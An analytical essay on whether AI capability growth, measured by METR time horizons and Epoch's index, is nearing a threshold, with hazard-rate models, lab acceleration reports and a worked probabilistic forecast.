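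A bend in the time-horizon trend can also come from how the horizon is measured. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those taking 30, while difficulty rises steadily outside that range. A steadily improving model's horizon would therefore grow from 3 minutes to 30 much faster than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This can't easily explain the fast growth since spring 2025, because o3's horizon was already about an hour and a half, above that range.

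Changes in spending are a more plausible explanation. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay on the January revision, estimates that reinforcement learning compute is growing about tenfold a year and predicts that this growth will slow once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of all compute. If reinforcement learning goes from 1% to 50% of a fixed training budget, its compute rises fiftyfold. After that it can only double within that budget, so further growth depends mostly on a larger one. Time horizons could therefore grow faster for a few years and then slow down again without any threshold in the models' capacities.

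### An index that rises in a straight line

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, rises in a nearly straight line over the period in which horizons rise sharply.

The two charts can describe the same progress. If an index rises by 15 points a year while horizons double every four months, each doubling corresponds to five points on the index, and the horizon plotted on a logarithmic axis rises in a straight line, as the index does. If hours were the natural unit of capability, the step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a horizon of about five hours, to Opus 4.6, with one of about 12, would be larger than all earlier progress in AI combined, but it was about 1.3 doublings.

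The index doesn't have a natural unit either. It is based on a formula in which a model of ability *C* gets a share 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) of the points on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. With *a* = 1, a model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty, 73% when it is one unit higher, 88% at two units and 95% at three. A rise from 50% to 73% therefore counts as the same amount of progress as a rise from 88% to 95%. A different S-shaped formula could fit the scores about equally well and give different intervals between models. Epoch also changed the index's zero and unit, which moved GPT-5's score from 2.7 to 150.

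Benchmarks change as models improve, because designers aim for tests that are hard but not impossible for current models. If new benchmarks cover a wider or narrower range of difficulty than the old ones, the trend may partly reflect the change in tests. An acceleration in both the index and METR's horizons is therefore weaker confirmation than it would be if the two measures were fully independent.

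Models with similar index scores can also differ in how useful they are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested the index's top two models on tasks from Epoch's own work. The models roughly tie on the index, but Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra on Epoch's tasks. Neither model met Epoch's standard for employees.

We can make any steadily rising curve straight by choosing a suitable scale, and no known theory determines which scale is right. We therefore can't identify a threshold from the shape of a single trend. Comparing periods or companies on one scale is somewhat more informative.

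METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that capabilities at Anthropic have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026). METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the assessment.

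dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, expected a substantial jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a moderate acceleration as Anthropic used it internally. METR argued against a jump alone, but a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the published points quite well. A jump at one model is closer to what a threshold would produce, though a larger model or a new training method could also cause one.

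### Could horizons grow faster than exponentially?

Some forecasters expect each doubling of AI's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, to come sooner than the last. They argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks may require new skills, while an agent that can run a one-month project already has nearly all the skills for a two-month one. There is also no obvious limit to the length of project a skilled person can complete, given enough time. If AI comes to match people at every length, its horizon on METR's scale will have no limit, which would require faster than exponential growth.

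Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 12 hours:

| Doublings | Horizon | Months if doublings take equal time | Months if each is 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | about 2 working months | 20 | 16 |
| 10 | about 6 working years | 40 | 26 |
| 20 | about 6,300 working years | 80 | 35 |
| No limit | infinite | never | 40 |

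Over the first five doublings, the two curves differ by less than four months in total, a gap that the wide confidence intervals would hide. Most of the warning time would have passed by the time the curves clearly separated.

Self-correction offers a mechanism. Suppose an agent makes one serious error every ten hours and any error it misses ruins the task. By the horizon-length formula, its 50% horizon is 6.9 hours divided by the share of errors it misses:

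| Share of errors missed | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14 hours |
| 40% | 17 hours |
| 30% | 23 hours |
| 20% | 35 hours |
| 10% | 69 hours |
| 0% | no limit |

If the share falls in equal steps, the horizon grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite when the share reaches zero. If the share halves at regular intervals, the horizon doubles at regular intervals. The dispute is therefore partly about whether agents will learn to catch every kind of error or will always miss some.

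Even if an agent detected every error, there could be a real threshold, because repairs cause new errors. As with Turing's ideas, the critical level is an average of one, in this case one new error per repair. At or above that level, the agent never finishes cleaning up. An agent just above it would eventually fail on any long project, while one somewhat below it could keep going if it had time for the extra repairs.

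The opposite intuition, that longer work could keep demanding new skills, is also reasonable. Someone starting a two-month software project might spend two weeks trying out several designs or learning a new programming language, which would make no sense on a one-month project.

The evidence so far doesn't settle whether horizons are growing faster than exponentially. METR found that an exponential curve fit the horizons of models released up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which would become infinite at a particular date. In August 2025, a reader replying to tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, took GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes as strong evidence against the faster-than-exponential curve in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress. That curve reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. The best model METR had measured by then had a 50% horizon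 of about five hours, so its 80% horizon was probably well short of four. Within weeks, horizons jumped with the release of Opus 4.6.

### A constant chance of failure

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025). It assumes that an agent has the same chance of making a fatal error in each minute of a task, where task length is the time a human would need. The success rate on a task of length *t* is then 2^(−*t*/*T*), where *T* is the agent's 50% horizon, so it halves each time the task gets longer by *T*.

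If the chance of failure per minute (the hazard) is constant throughout a task, the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth. An agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% success could do only ten minutes of work at 99%. Nothing in this model makes long tasks easier than short ones, so horizons grow faster than exponentially only if the hazard falls faster than exponentially. Ord noted that people's success rates fall more slowly with task length than a constant hazard implies, perhaps because people correct their mistakes.

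GPT-5's published horizons, 25 minutes at 80% and 137 minutes at 50%, fix the S-shaped curve that METR fits, so we can compare it with Ord's:

| Task length | METR's curve | Constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 66% | 74% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |
| 24 hours | 13% | 0.07% |

GPT-5 did worse than a constant hazard predicts on short tasks, and METR's curve implies that it would do much better than predicted on long ones. Self-correction could cause this pattern, but so could differences in difficulty between tasks of the same length, which were clearly large. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 succeeded in every run on about a third, failed in every run on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If every task of a given length had the success rate Ord's formula gives, all six runs would have the same result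 on only 3% to 7% of these tasks.

A single hazard rate for all tasks is therefore too simple, but each task could still have its own constant rate. Experimenters could test self-correction directly by planting an error partway through a long task and checking whether the agent finishes as often as it does without the error.

### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's trend with figures OpenAI and Google have published on their internal AI use. The projection for the best model in September 2026 was 26.7 hours at 80% success. Naam reports that this is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts those figures at about 12 and 9 minutes. When he compared the same models on both measures, the gaps were 33-fold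 and 41-fold. He also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than the projections did.

Part of the gap may come from impossible requests. If 15% of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. Under a constant hazard, that cuts its 80% horizon to about a quarter of its original length. If 19% are impossible, the horizon falls to about an eighteenth. An 80% horizon on unfiltered work is therefore very sensitive to impossible requests, but nearly one request in five would have to be impossible to explain most of a 33-fold gap.

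### The case for a coming jump

The older argument for a sudden takeoff is that the least and most intelligent humans have almost the same brain design, so AI should pass quickly from below the whole human range to above it. *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3*, a 2025 essay, attributes this view to Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom and rejects it. If AI stayed within the human range for a long time, that would count against the view. In mathematics, AI took about 16 months to go from solving school olympiad problems to helping Levent Alpöge prove the Riemann hypothesis, which fits the view well. In ordinary office research, models have been useful for years but still don't meet an employer's standard.

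By 2025, Herd thought that reaching human-level AI required only better integration of memory, careful reasoning and learning on the job, not a breakthrough. He was less sure how much memory would add, and thought its effect might range from minor to making new kinds of work possible. He also suggested that METR's tasks might happen to need little memory, in which case the horizon trend would show neither the memory bottleneck nor the effect of removing it. The clearest evidence against his view would be an agent with good long-term memory that did no better on month-long projects than the same model without it. The 2026 mathematics results don't test this, since most came from a single prompt.

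The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, sharply shortened its forecasts in November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, every author expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up one company's research. If that speed-up stayed near twofold through 2027 while the models kept improving, it would be strong evidence against these forecasts.

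This forecast depends on a feedback loop, in which better AI does more research and the research produces better AI. Suppose each doubling of capability makes the next one twice as hard but also triples the effective research effort. Each doubling then takes two thirds as long as the last. If the first takes 12 months, the next takes 8 and the one after that about 5, and infinitely many fit into three years. If research effort rises only 1.5 times with each doubling, the doublings take 12, 16 and about 21 months, and progress slows. The threshold lies where effort grows exactly as fast as difficulty. This is a true threshold in the research process, but it doesn't show whether extra thinking suddenly starts to pay on a single task.

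Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, thinks the Anthropic assessment clearly brings forward the expected date when AI fully automates AI research, but only moderately raises the chance that progress will then accelerate. A twofold speed-up rules out the strongest claims that a shortage of compute for experiments would cancel the benefit of extra labour, though the shortage could still matter later.

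### The case for continuity

The gradual takeoff Christiano describes could still be fast. In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), he predicted that world output would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled in a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, far faster than the world economy has ever grown. The prediction would be wrong if output doubled in one year without first doubling over four. As of 2026, it is far from being tested, because economic growth lags far behind progress on benchmarks.

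In October 2026, Google DeepMind found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate, but Gemini 4 Argon scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organisational investment.

Several above-trend models in a row without unusual increases in compute would be hard to reconcile with that account. The company's position has also become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains, according to The News International. Google and Anthropic could also both be right about their own progress. If a threshold exists, companies would probably cross it at different times, so a steady index at one company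 is weak evidence about the next model at another.

AISI's estimates show how quickly a steady trend can go out of date. In November 2025 it estimated that horizons on hacking tasks doubled every eight months, and by February it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated break or part of a new trend, partly because only six of its tasks take experts eight hours or more.

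### The case for a missing capacity

In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that no known way of improving language models would lead to AI as generally capable as people. He expected reinforcement learning and longer reasoning to work where answers are easy to check and to help little elsewhere. Models could produce good ideas, but on their own they picked out the good ones no better than chance, so producing extra drafts would be useless.

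Ruthenis wrote that if long reasoning led to AI "solving" mathematics, which he didn't expect, the rest of his predictions might fail as well. AI has not solved all of mathematics, but the results of 2026 go far beyond what he expected, so his case is now much weaker. The proofs also contradict his prediction that reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. His distinction between work that is easy to check and work that isn't has held up better. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

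The essay against ten-year timelines argued that human thinking combines a generator that produces thoughts with an assessor that deliberately judges them, and that language models have only the generator. They can imitate the assessor by writing out their reasoning and checking the conclusion. The essay guessed that the best models of early 2025 could manage about four dependent steps this way. It expected models to have more trouble when a step is hard to verify, and the most trouble when they have to invent a new concept. Its best guess was that human-level AI was over ten years away, perhaps 15.

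The essay allowed that sequential reasoning might turn out to be a single trick, which could take models from four steps to 1,000 within two years. Something like that seems to have happened on checkable problems. GPT-5 added up lists of over 2,000 numbers in August 2025, and the 2026 proofs contain long chains of dependent argument. This is strong evidence against the idea that models can't reason in sequence without a separate assessor, but weaker evidence against the idea that they judge their own work badly. In Hong's tests, models relied on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work.

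AI systems could lack a capacity today and still improve suddenly once they gain it. If poor judgement is what limits them on open-ended work, progress there will stay slow until judgement improves, and may then be fast. Those who emphasise the missing capacity and those who forecast a jump disagree mostly about how hard that capacity is to build.

### Putting a possible threshold into a forecast

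Forecasters have recently both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August. The best model that August had a horizon of just over two hours. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast for the end of that year was a 24-hour horizon, but by early March she thought her forecasts for software looked much too conservative.

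One expected jump did not happen, and another happened that few expected. Together they are good reasons to widen a forecast, because moving the central date earlier would account only for the unexpected jump. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance to steady progress, 15% to a threshold that models will soon cross, and 25% to a missing capacity that will take years to build. The table gives invented chances of reaching some milestone.

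| Within | Steady progress | Threshold soon | Missing capacity | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 5% | 60% | 0% | 12% |
| 2 years | 50% | 90% | 5% | 45% |
| 5 years | 95% | 100% | 25% | 78% |
| 10 years | 100% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

The central date hardly moves compared with steady progress alone, but the chance that the milestone arrives within six months more than doubles, and the chance that it takes over five years rises from 5% to 22%. Both changes matter to anyone preparing for it, because an early arrival and a late one call for different plans.

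The forecaster should also name in advance the signs that would shift the weights:

- A new model keeps gaining from larger token budgets on tasks where its close predecessor levelled off.
- Agents finish long tasks about as often after a planted error as without one.
- The 80% horizon catches up with the 50% horizon on tasks of similar difficulty.
- Experts start using AI-designed evaluations or research plans that they would have rejected a few months earlier.
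- Horizons on companies' internal work begin to grow faster than horizons on benchmarks.

Each sign should count in proportion to how much more likely it is under one explanation than under the others. If the first sign is four times as likely with a nearby threshold as without one, seeing it would raise the probability of a nearby threshold from 15% to about 41%. Another record on METR's plot would raise it much less, since we would also expect new records if progress were steady.
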